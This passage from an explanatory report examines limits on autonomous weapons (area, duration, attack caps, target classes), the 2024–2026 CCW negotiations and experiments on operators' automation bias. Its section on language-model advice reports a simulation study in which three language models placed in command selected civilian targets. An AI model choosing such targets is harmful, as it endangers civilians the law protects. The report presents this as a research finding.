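Searching a small area can be riskier than searching a large one if the small area contains more civilian vehicles. On the edge of a town with 50 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the same munition searching 4 square kilometres would be expected to make 2 false matches, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one. Planners also need to know which civilian objects are present, as well as how many, because the average false-match rate can mislead. If the 2 vehicles in the farmland corner were armoured ambulances that the munition mistook for targets 8 per cent of the time, the risk would be about 15 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

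The formula also assumes that the munition examines each vehicle only once. If it circles and examines all 20 vehicles in the large area five times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error each time, the risk of at least one false match rises from 18 to 63 per cent. If its errors come from a vehicle's fixed features, such as the shape of the hull, further looks add much less risk, because it will usually classify the vehicle the same way each time. The risk is lower if the munition finds a tank early, because it will then stop searching and encounter fewer civilian vehicles.

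The munition may search a different area from the one marked on the map. Suppose a commander approves a square with sides of 2 kilometres, an area of 4 square kilometres. If navigation errors let the munition stray 200 metres beyond every side, it can search up to 5.8 square kilometres, 44 per cent more than the commander approved. The same error adds only 13 per cent to a square of 40 square kilometres. A commander who relies on a very small area should leave a margin inside the boundary for position errors and the reach of the blast.

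The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to situations where civilians and civilian objects are absent. The density in the formula would then be zero, and the recogniser's mistakes would matter only if civilians had been overlooked or had returned. Armed forces sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out, but this is harder in a city, where planners must also consider indirect harm, such as the effect on a hospital if a strike cuts off its water.

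### Limits on duration

The longer a search lasts, the more vehicles enter the area. Suppose the 4-square-kilometre corner contains 2 civilian vehicles at first and another 12 arrive by road each hour. In a ten-minute search, the munition encounters about 4 vehicles, and the risk of a false match is about 4 per cent. In an hour-long search, it encounters 14 and the risk rises to 13 per cent, which removes most of the benefit of the smaller area.

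Traffic also depends on the time of day. An hour's search during a night curfew may be safer than a ten-minute search when farmers are driving to market. The commander should also count the time from the last good look at the area, which may be well before launch. If a 20-minute search begins two hours after the scouts' report, the information is 140 minutes old by the time the search ends.

An object's legal status can change even if nothing enters or leaves the area. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers and then returns to civilian use. The value of destroying a target can also change. Destroying a radar that could detect an air raid may be worth much less once the aircraft have returned home. An attack that would have been proportionate at launch may then no longer justify the same risk to civilians.

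A landmine stays where soldiers put it and attacks only what touches or approaches it, so its area is tiny, but without a time limit it may still work long after they have left. Governments have responded by limiting duration. A 1907 treaty on naval contact mines required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines added limits on how long they could operate, as well as fencing and monitoring. In 1997 an overwhelming majority of states decided that these measures were not enough for mines designed to be triggered by people, and agreed to ban them.

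### What a cap on attacks does

A cap on the number of attacks limits how much damage a faulty weapon can do before a person has to intervene. If half of a weapon's matches are wrong, it will make about five wrongful attacks when allowed ten strikes, but has a 50% chance of making one when allowed a single strike. The cap does not make any individual strike more likely to be right, nor does it limit the harm from that strike, since a single missile can destroy a full bus.

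An army can get around a cap on attacks per weapon by launching more weapons. A hundred munitions that each strike once can make as many attacks as one drone that strikes a hundred times, and a fault in their common software could affect all of them. A useful cap therefore applies to the whole operation. After a few strikes, someone should check what the weapons have hit before authorising more.

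The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) is a precedent for combining a cap on the number of munitions with other limits. It exempts a weapon that scatters smaller munitions from its ban only if the weapon contains fewer than ten of them, and each is designed to detect and attack a single target object and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. The states that drafted the convention did not think a low number was enough if each small munition could strike indiscriminately.

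*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack in which a cap alone achieved little. In about 2024, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, killing at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets and that the people who launched the drones knew "everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

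Each drone could presumably explode only once, so the attack was limited to ten strikes. But if Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the only restriction that affected who died was the choice of field. A wounded soldier or a medic there would have been at as much risk as anyone else. A manufacturer's boast is weak evidence of how the software chose its targets. As of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon aimed directly at people.

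A cap on the number of attacks also requires a definition of one attack. Six strikes by one weapon could count as six attacks or as one attack in six parts. The ICRC counts an attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, and considers each attack to begin when a person activates the weapon. The commander must therefore be able to justify each of the six strikes.

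Several governments, including those of Australia, France and Britain, hold that a commander should assess military advantage for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for related strikes. If a force sends loitering munitions against the radars of a single air-defence system, it may consider what each strike contributes to disabling the system. But the attack must be a finite event with defined limits.

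### Which targets a sensor can recognise

Limits on area, duration and number of attacks reduce how many objects the weapon encounters and strikes. A limit on the class of target determines how much the weapon would have to identify about each object from sensor data for an attack to be lawful.

| Class of target | What makes an attack lawful | What a sensor can detect | How quickly the status can change |
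|---|---|---|---|
| Military by nature, such as a tank, warship or military radar | Its military character, if destroying it offers a definite advantage | Often a distinctive shape, heat pattern or emission | Usually slowly, although a crew can surrender in seconds |
| Military by use, such as a bus carrying troops | What people are using it for now | The same bus, whoever is inside | Within minutes |
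| Military by location or purpose, such as a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | Its position or the enemy's plans | The same bridge, whatever the plans are | Whenever the plans change |
| People | Being a combatant, or a civilian taking direct part in the fighting, and not being wounded or surrendering | A body, its movements and perhaps a weapon | Within seconds |

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object is being used for a military purpose must presume that it is not. Software has no direct equivalent of this doubt. It can be programmed not to attack when its confidence score is low, but it may identify a bus with a high score and have no information about who is using it.

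Objects that are military by nature avoid most of this difficulty and are easier to tell apart from civilian ones. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to attacking such objects. This limit would not remove the need for judgement, and the ICRC does not claim it would. A tank that its crew abandoned weeks ago may no longer be worth destroying, and a strike on a working tank beside a crowded clinic may cause excessive harm.

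A rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature would restrict what commanders may aim at, but it would not by itself stop a weapon from hitting something else by mistake. An armoured ambulance is not a military objective by nature, but a munition that attacks armoured hulls would still strike it. The rule would have to be combined with a target profile narrow enough to exclude ambulances, or with an area that contained none.

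### The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC is not seeking a ban on all autonomous weapons. Laurent Gisel told reporters in August 2026 that bans were essential for two categories: weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to attack people directly. Al-Monitor reported that the ICRC considers these two categories the most unacceptable.

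The legal argument for the second ban is that a person needs a lot of context to decide whether someone else is a lawful target. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may lose protection for as long as the theft lasts. Both could make the same movements. Similarly, a soldier who bends to put down a rifle may resemble one who is about to raise it. States also interpret the white flag differently. Belgium and France, among others, take it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a request to negotiate.

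A wounded soldier may lie still, wave in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help. The law protects the soldier in each case, so a target profile would have to recognise an open-ended range of behaviour. The commander cannot make up for this at launch, because she does not know whom the weapon will find or what that person will be doing. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of breaking the law.

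Used at scale, these weapons could also violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm that keeps searching a trench for human shapes could strike each survivor who moves. An artillery barrage can also kill wounded soldiers, but survivors can surrender once it ends. The ICRC says only that such a swarm may be unlawful, depending on the circumstances and how it is used.

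Campaigners add an objection based on human dignity, which better recognition would not answer. Human Rights Watch also argues that profiles that represent people by data such as weight, heat or sound could discriminate by age, gender or race. Article 36 doubts that checking data sets for bias would be an adequate safeguard.

The ICRC's working paper warns that police could also use these weapons away from battlefields, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Criminals and armed groups could also acquire or modify them. A target profile for people would be more useful to a criminal than one for warships, because it could be used almost anywhere.

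States have treated people and objects differently in earlier bans. They banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and they banned lasers designed to blind people but still allow lasers that disable equipment. The ICRC considers early bans the most successful, because no army has to give up a weapon it already relies on. This argument is weaker if armies have already started to use the weapons. The mine ban greatly reduced the number of victims, but some military powers still refuse to give up mines before their potential adversaries do.

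### The objections of states that resist

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States were among the states opposing new binding instruments, on the grounds that existing law is sufficient. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers, whatever the weapon. On this view, using a weapon is already unlawful in circumstances where it cannot be used within those rules, and a weapon that can be used lawfully should not be banned because of its design.

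The proposed limits would also forbid some attacks that are lawful now. Soldiers may lawfully attack a bus while it is carrying enemy troops to the front, but an autonomous weapon could not if its targets were limited to military objectives by nature. A defender of these weapons could argue that this rewards an enemy who moves troops in civilian vehicles, which puts civilians in greater danger. A ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons would apply even in a stretch of desert where scouts had seen only enemy infantry.

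An army could still attack the bus or the infantry with a weapon whose operator chose the target. The limits would therefore hamper the army most where jamming prevented an operator from choosing, and there nobody could correct the weapon's mistakes either. In the desert, the absence of civilians would remove one source of error, but the first strikes would wound some of the infantry, and the weapon would have to recognise the wounded.

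The ICRC derives most of its recommendations from existing law, but it also says in its working paper that states should strengthen the legal framework beyond that law where necessary. Critics are therefore right that some of the limits would be new. The limits may still be needed, because states disagree about what existing law requires. A manufacturer in one country may conclude that an anti-personnel drone is lawful, while a manufacturer in another concludes from the same treaty that it is not. A specific rule would settle the matter in advance, but it would also rule out some lawful uses.

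In the expert group, states also argued about whether the text could contain terms that existing law does not use. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that, at the March 2026 session, some delegations opposed concepts related to human control for this reason. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century.

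The wording of a standard affects how it limits use. A commander who honestly believed that a 40-square-kilometre search was reasonable might satisfy a standard of good faith and care. Under a requirement to control the effects, an investigator would also ask whether she could have known what was on the roads.

### How the limits changed in the drafts

The expert group's July 2024 draft said states "must" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area, the scale of operation and the number of engagements, but it gave no maximum for any of them. It also did not restrict targets to military objectives by nature or forbid attacks on people. The organisation Article 36 called for a complete ban on systems that target people.

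By May 2025, the GGE on LAWS draft included a provision that the ICRC regards as limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. In the December 2025 version, the GGE asked states to restrict these weapons to "military objects" and to a defined perimeter, to make harm to civilians less likely. "Military objects" is a looser phrase, since an army could argue that a bus counts as one while it is carrying soldiers.

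The December draft kept the limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, but said that states "should" adopt them. Their stated purpose was to ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. Tying the limits to this purpose is sensible, because a one-hour limit may be strict in a town and unnecessarily short at sea. But it also leaves each state to decide what is adequate.

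Some participants at a January 2026 consultation for observers, including states outside the convention and civil society groups, asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The draft report that the chair circulated in July contained no such ban and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature.

The ICRC told governments in August that these two gaps significantly undermined the text. It proposed one new paragraph to restore the restriction and another to ban weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase also used in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ban would also cover any other target profile that represents people. Even so, the ICRC considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations and urged states to adopt it, presumably because reopening the whole text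 risked losing other protections.

During the final week of talks, Switzerland and Austria described the revised text as a minimum, and Brazil warned that any further dilution would be untenable, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was sufficient to begin negotiations.

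In November, a conference of the convention's member states failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty because of American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). As the debate about targeting people continued, ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urged states on 3 December to revisit a specific ban.

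### Who checks the limits after launch

A weapon can enforce limits on the duration and number of attacks with a clock and a counter. Jamming can defeat a limit on area, so designers could have the weapon compare two independent methods of navigation and stop attacking if the results conflict.

The limit on targets is the hardest for a weapon to check. If its target-recognition software misclassifies an ambulance as a troop carrier, the weapon will also classify the attack as within the limit. Only another source of information, such as a different kind of sensor or a person watching, could reveal the mistake.

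Someone also has to check that the facts behind the limits are still true. The commander may have chosen the 4-square-kilometre corner because the farmers had left, but the munition's clock and counter will not show whether they have come back. Soldiers could close the road, or scouts could watch it and warn the operator. These precautions resemble the fencing and monitoring that the 1996 protocol requires for some mines. They are much easier where the army already controls the ground than deep in enemy territory, where long-range weapons search.

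A cap on the number of attacks is harder to enforce when weapons operate in a group. Suppose ten reusable drones share a limit of three strikes. If jamming cuts the links between them and each drone counts only its own strikes, they could make 30. It would be safer to choose three drones before launch and authorise only those to strike, once each. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, the components that find a target, confirm it and attack it may change with the circumstances. An army that used such a network would need to apply its limits to every component that could take part in an attack.

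The limits provide little control if the weapon can change them. The July 2024 draft ruled out any change to the mission's parameters without appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft ruled out only significant changes, and Acheson reports that some observers were concerned about this wording. A weapon might extend its search by five minutes several times without its designers considering any one extension significant. A simpler rule would let the weapon tighten its limits by itself but never loosen them.

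Türkiye stated for the record in September 2026 that the adopted text did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised, including functions for self-protection. Evading a missile would not affect the limit on targets, but if self-protection includes firing at whatever launched the missile, the weapon could attack a kind of target that nobody had put on its list. A commander would need to know whether she was authorising the weapon to fire back.

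The ICRC does not think limits set in advance, or built-in features such as a self-deactivation timer, can satisfy the duty of precaution by themselves, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. For example, if a scout sees a convoy enter the search area, a warning can protect the people in the convoy only if it reaches someone who has the authority to stop the munition and can still do so.

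## Biases in human judgement of machine recommendations

An operator with a working link, enough time and full authority to stop an attack can still let a mistaken strike go ahead because she accepts the machine's identification of the target. In Wood and Rebera's account of how a human check should work, an opaque recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but an operator watches the video, sees no weapon and catches the mistake. This works only if the label does not change what she sees in the video. Researchers have tested people's judgement in this position, mostly with students and online volunteers and more recently with military cadets. The results range from a slight shift towards the machine's answer to a severe loss of accuracy among experts.

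### Where each bias enters a targeting decision

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition, which covers two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following wrong advice, and an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

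Complacency is a lapse in checking that sets in when a machine is usually right, and it can lead to omission errors. If the machine labels an ambulance "troop carrier", a complacent operator doesn't look at the vehicle's roof. An operator with automation bias may look, notice something like a red cross, and still trust the label.

In the early 2000s, Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* used the decision ladder, a diagram of the steps in making a decision, to show which steps a recommendation lets people skip. In their version, for redirecting missiles in flight, an operator receives an alert, observes the missiles and targets, compares the options and predicts their consequences. She then chooses a missile, plans the change and carries it out. A recommendation lets her skip comparing the options and predicting their consequences. The software has compared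 the options for her, but without information that only she has, such as an intelligence report that another target is about to appear.

Other biases affect other steps. In the hypothetical examples below, an operator watches the farmland munition's video and must approve each strike.

| Step | Bias | How it could affect the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for problems | Complacency | The munition has been right all week, so she stops checking the video |
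| Gathering and reading evidence | Confirmation bias: favouring evidence that fits an existing belief | Scouts reported troop carriers, so she reads a blurred hull as one and doesn't zoom in |
| Identifying the target | Automation bias | She sees a possible red cross but goes with the label |
| Identifying the target | Algorithm aversion: rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine | The software correctly labels an ambulance, and she overrules it |
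| Weighing the options | Framing: choosing differently when the same facts are put differently | "90 per cent likely to be hostile" persuades her, but "1 in 10 chance of a mistake" would not have |
| Deciding whether to strike | Action bias: preferring to do something rather than wait | She approves the strike now, although another pass would show the roof |

The biases can reinforce one another. If a scouts' report leads an operator to expect a troop carrier and the software then suggests one, she may treat the suggestion as independent evidence, even if the munition's designers built the same expectation into the software.

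### The Tomahawk experiment

The US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and expected to use up to 128 in a single strike. Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send when a new target appeared.

Sixty-four students at the University of Virginia received about an hour and a half of training and a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student made one decision with the table alone and one with added circles that ranked the possible missiles. For half of the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because its algorithm could not take into account intelligence that the students had received.

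The students decided significantly faster with a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Recommendations did not significantly affect overall accuracy. But students whose recommendation was wrong chose correctly significantly less often than those whose recommendation was right, even though they had the information they needed to reject the wrong recommendation.

This was an early warning about weapon control, but it is weak evidence by current standards. Each student made only two decisions, on paper, and Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that their test of accuracy did not establish cause and effect. The experiment also didn't record what each student would have chosen just before seeing the recommendation. Later researchers fixed this by asking people to answer both before and after seeing the advice.

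### Advice on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

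In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

Horowitz and Kahn found that how much people relied on the AI depended on their background in the subject, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. This rose to 25 per cent in the middle range and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of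 it.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts changes to right answers the same as changes to wrong ones, so some of the reliance it measures was sensible. Few participants were real experts, since only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly. The results for people who did badly in the practice rounds are more useful. As their AI background increased, the share of their changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

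How often people changed their answers after AI advice also varied with their skill at the task. Those who got every practice round right did so about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

### The same test with West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public could stand in for the low-ranking personnel who identify aircraft, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform the task differently. A later experiment gave reason to expect a difference. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

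In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

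The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to the adviser's quality. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot show that it does. West Point selects its cadets, who scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

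Cadets apparently rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion. The figures probably exaggerate the problem, because they seem to include trials in which the correct advice matched the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change. The analysis includes 1,592 easier AI trials for civilians, close to the total of about 1,560 that the design would have produced for 702 people (702 × 5 × 4/9). Kahn and colleagues also concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

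*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026) provides clearer evidence of aversion. In the study, 57 computer science students judged recommendations about cyber threats and tended to disagree with those that came from AI. An army that trains operators only to distrust machines could therefore replace excessive trust with excessive distrust. An operator who overrules software that has correctly identified an ambulance could kill the people inside.

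### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference in two simulated drone-strike experiments, the first with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and the second with 423 Americans online.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike can do. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

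When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72.1 per cent initially to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The reversal rates cover both correct and incorrect first answers. People were somewhat less willing to abandon correct answers, but the fall in accuracy shows that they abandoned many of them, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

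Changes in confidence help to explain why. In the laboratory, people who gave in to the robot were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have deferred without being convinced. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. An operator whose first guess is wrong could likewise become more confident in it if the software happens to agree.

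People were less willing to reverse a judgement that a site held civilians than one that it held enemies. This is the opposite of an action bias, though firing in a game differs from firing under orders while a target escapes. With a real weapon, such reluctance would prevent a strike that needs the operator's approval, but not one that the operator can only veto. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people consider harmful inaction less blameworthy than harmful action, which could make operators more likely to leave a veto unused.

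In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker influence. They asked 295 online volunteers to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Guidance supposedly from either AI or people appeared beside each face, and half of it was wrong. On average, volunteers agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones.

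Most of the agreement with the 17 wrong answers would have happened without the guidance, so most of it was not automation bias. People in an earlier study classified faces correctly 67 per cent of the time without guidance. At that rate, people's own answers would match about 27 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. The guidance therefore changed roughly four answers in each set of 40. The benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 66 per cent.

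These experiments may have had different results because only Pearson's volunteers could check what they were judging. They could look at the face while they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had disappeared, so when they doubted themselves they had little to go on except the robot's opinion. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that an operator with a clear, current picture is better able to resist a wrong label than one whose video has just frozen.

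### How far the results apply to trained operators

Professional experience helps people resist wrong advice, but it can fail badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

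| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of these mammograms. Reading mammograms is their ordinary work, so unfamiliarity with the task is unlikely to explain the result. However, the suggestions came from the experimenters rather than a real product, and they were wrong unusually often after the first ten.

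Long use of a machine may worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A weapon operator may watch a machine work correctly for months, whereas an experimental volunteer uses it for a few minutes. The operator's skill should make her better than the volunteer at recognising an error, but her experience of the machine gives her less reason to look for one.

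Tiredness causes a further problem that a short online survey would not detect. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing in undersea threat detection* (2025), software that pointed out possible threats did not improve people's performance when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. An army therefore could not rely on a tired operator's confidence to decide which of her judgements to check.

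Another experiment tested whether familiarity changes how people take moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months during command exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean about 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million.

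After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The casualty figures stayed the same throughout and only the adviser's emphasis changed, so this is the closest of these experiments to a test of framing. The robot group and the human group changed at almost the same rate, although some cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals.

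The experiment had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. With only 21 cadets in the human group, it could also have missed a modest difference between the advisers. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, a change of mind was not necessarily an error. Still, a weapon's screen that shows the number of enemy vehicles destroyed but not the people at risk nearby could similarly shift an operator's priorities without stating anything false.

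The missile, aircraft and drone experiments show that wrong advice can mislead people who have the authority to reject it. Their percentages should not go into a weapon's safety case, because the participants were students, volunteers and cadets using unfamiliar machines in games with no lives at stake. The error rate for a real weapon depends on its operators, its screen and how often its advice is wrong. An armed force would have to measure that rate by planting wrong recommendations in realistic exercises.

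### Advice from language models

The older experiments used labels, circles or a robot's short remarks, but a language model can write a whole argument for attacking a target. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised study in which physicians also showed significant automation bias when a language model helped them with a diagnosis, even when the model was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured prose makes the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

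The quality of the advice matters too. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models in command (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1), and all three selected civilian targets. These models are now out of date, so their error rates may not apply to current ones. No people took part, so the simulations don't show whether a commander would have caught the mistakes.

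Drinkall separates software that helps people observe a battlefield from software that suggests what to do. A map of vehicles leaves the top of Cummings and Guerlain's ladder to the operator. If she is instead given a written plan with three options, she may choose among them without noticing that the list omits waiting for better video. She could make this omission error even after checking every sentence in the plan.

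### Deciding before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing functions" are steps designed to make people think before they accept advice. They include asking people to commit to an answer first, making them pause, and showing the advice only on request. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced over-reliance on AI in an experiment on planning healthy meals.

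In Holbrook's study, all the participants identified the target before they heard from the robot, and most still changed their minds when it disagreed. Simply having people answer first therefore gives little protection if they have no good way to check their answer. It does leave a record, which would let a supervisor look more closely at strikes that an operator approved only after the software contradicted her.

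The first answer may not be independent either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The bias even spread to ambiguous images. An operator who had trained for months with software that mistakes ambulances for troop carriers might learn to make the same mistake, and her own judgement would then wrongly confirm the software's answer. Practice without the software, using targets whose identity the trainers know, would help to reveal this.

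### Showing uncertainty

Encouragingly, the cadets relied less on advice from a system that was still in testing. The matched civilians did not, so a warning about reliability may help only people who know how to act on it. In the full nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn found that the description of testing mattered mainly to people with above-average trust in AI.

These descriptions applied to the adviser as a whole. Weapons designers are more likely to show a score for each target, which can also mislead. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) tested the prediction that mock forensic examiners would think the candidate with the high confidence score looked most like the criminal. They compared three candidate faces with high, medium and low scores, assigned at random. If a number can change how similar two faces look,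 an operator who sees "94 per cent" before she sees the vehicle may not be judging it independently. Designers could show her the video first and the score afterwards.

### Training on failures

Several results suggest that operators should see a system fail during training. The radiologists in Dratsch's study deferred heavily to a system whose first ten suggestions were correct, and Lyell and Coiera's review links a system's consistent accuracy to more errors by its users. These findings give reason to expect such training to work, but neither tested it. The West Point comparison isn't a test either, because nobody randomly assigned cadets to receive military training or go without.

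A proper test would randomly assign operators to train with or without planted failures, then measure months later how many rare errors they catch. It should also count how often they reject correct advice, since a course full of failures could teach them to distrust all of the machine's advice.

Wood and Rebera favour a broader approach, in which armies develop practical judgement, the ability to notice what matters in a situation that no rule covers. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to attack. Wood and Rebera add that human traits such as practical judgement cannot be quantified, which would make it hard for an army to tell whether its training had worked.

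*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends keeping designs consistent, especially for systems that manufacturers are likely to upgrade, and clearly telling existing users when a design changes. If a red box meant "possible target" in one version of the software and "confirmed target" in the next, an experienced operator could be more likely to misread it than a new one.

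### A second reviewer

The experiments described here did not test a second reviewer, but they suggest that one might fail by trusting the first. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of wrong recommendations and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). The figure stays at 30 per cent if the second reviewer just accepts the first's judgement.

A second reviewer is unlikely to judge a strike independently if they can see that a colleague has approved it. Human guidance influenced Pearson's volunteers about as much as AI guidance did, and Tossell's cadets followed human and robot advisers at similar rates. The first reviewer's approval would therefore act as another recommendation. The second reviewer should see the video without the software's label or the colleague's verdict. Preferably, they should also have another source of information, because two people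 looking at the same blurred image can make the same mistake.

Wood and Rebera note that another machine could do the second check without getting tired or distracted. But if engineers trained both machines on similar pictures, the second might also mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier.

### Explanations

An explanation can help an operator find a machine's mistake, or give her another reason to believe the mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to understand can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI.

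In Holbrook's online experiment, participants reversed their answers in about 68 per cent of disagreements with robots that talked to them about their choices, and 65 per cent with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. The robots' talk contained no evidence about the target, so this small difference suggests that a conversational adviser can be slightly more persuasive without being more informative.

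For the farmland munition, the message "the vehicle matches the troop carrier profile" would only repeat the identification. "No medical marking detected, but the roof is not visible" would be more useful, because the operator would know to check the roof. She would still need another camera angle, or the option to wait, to do so.

### Leaving out the recommendation

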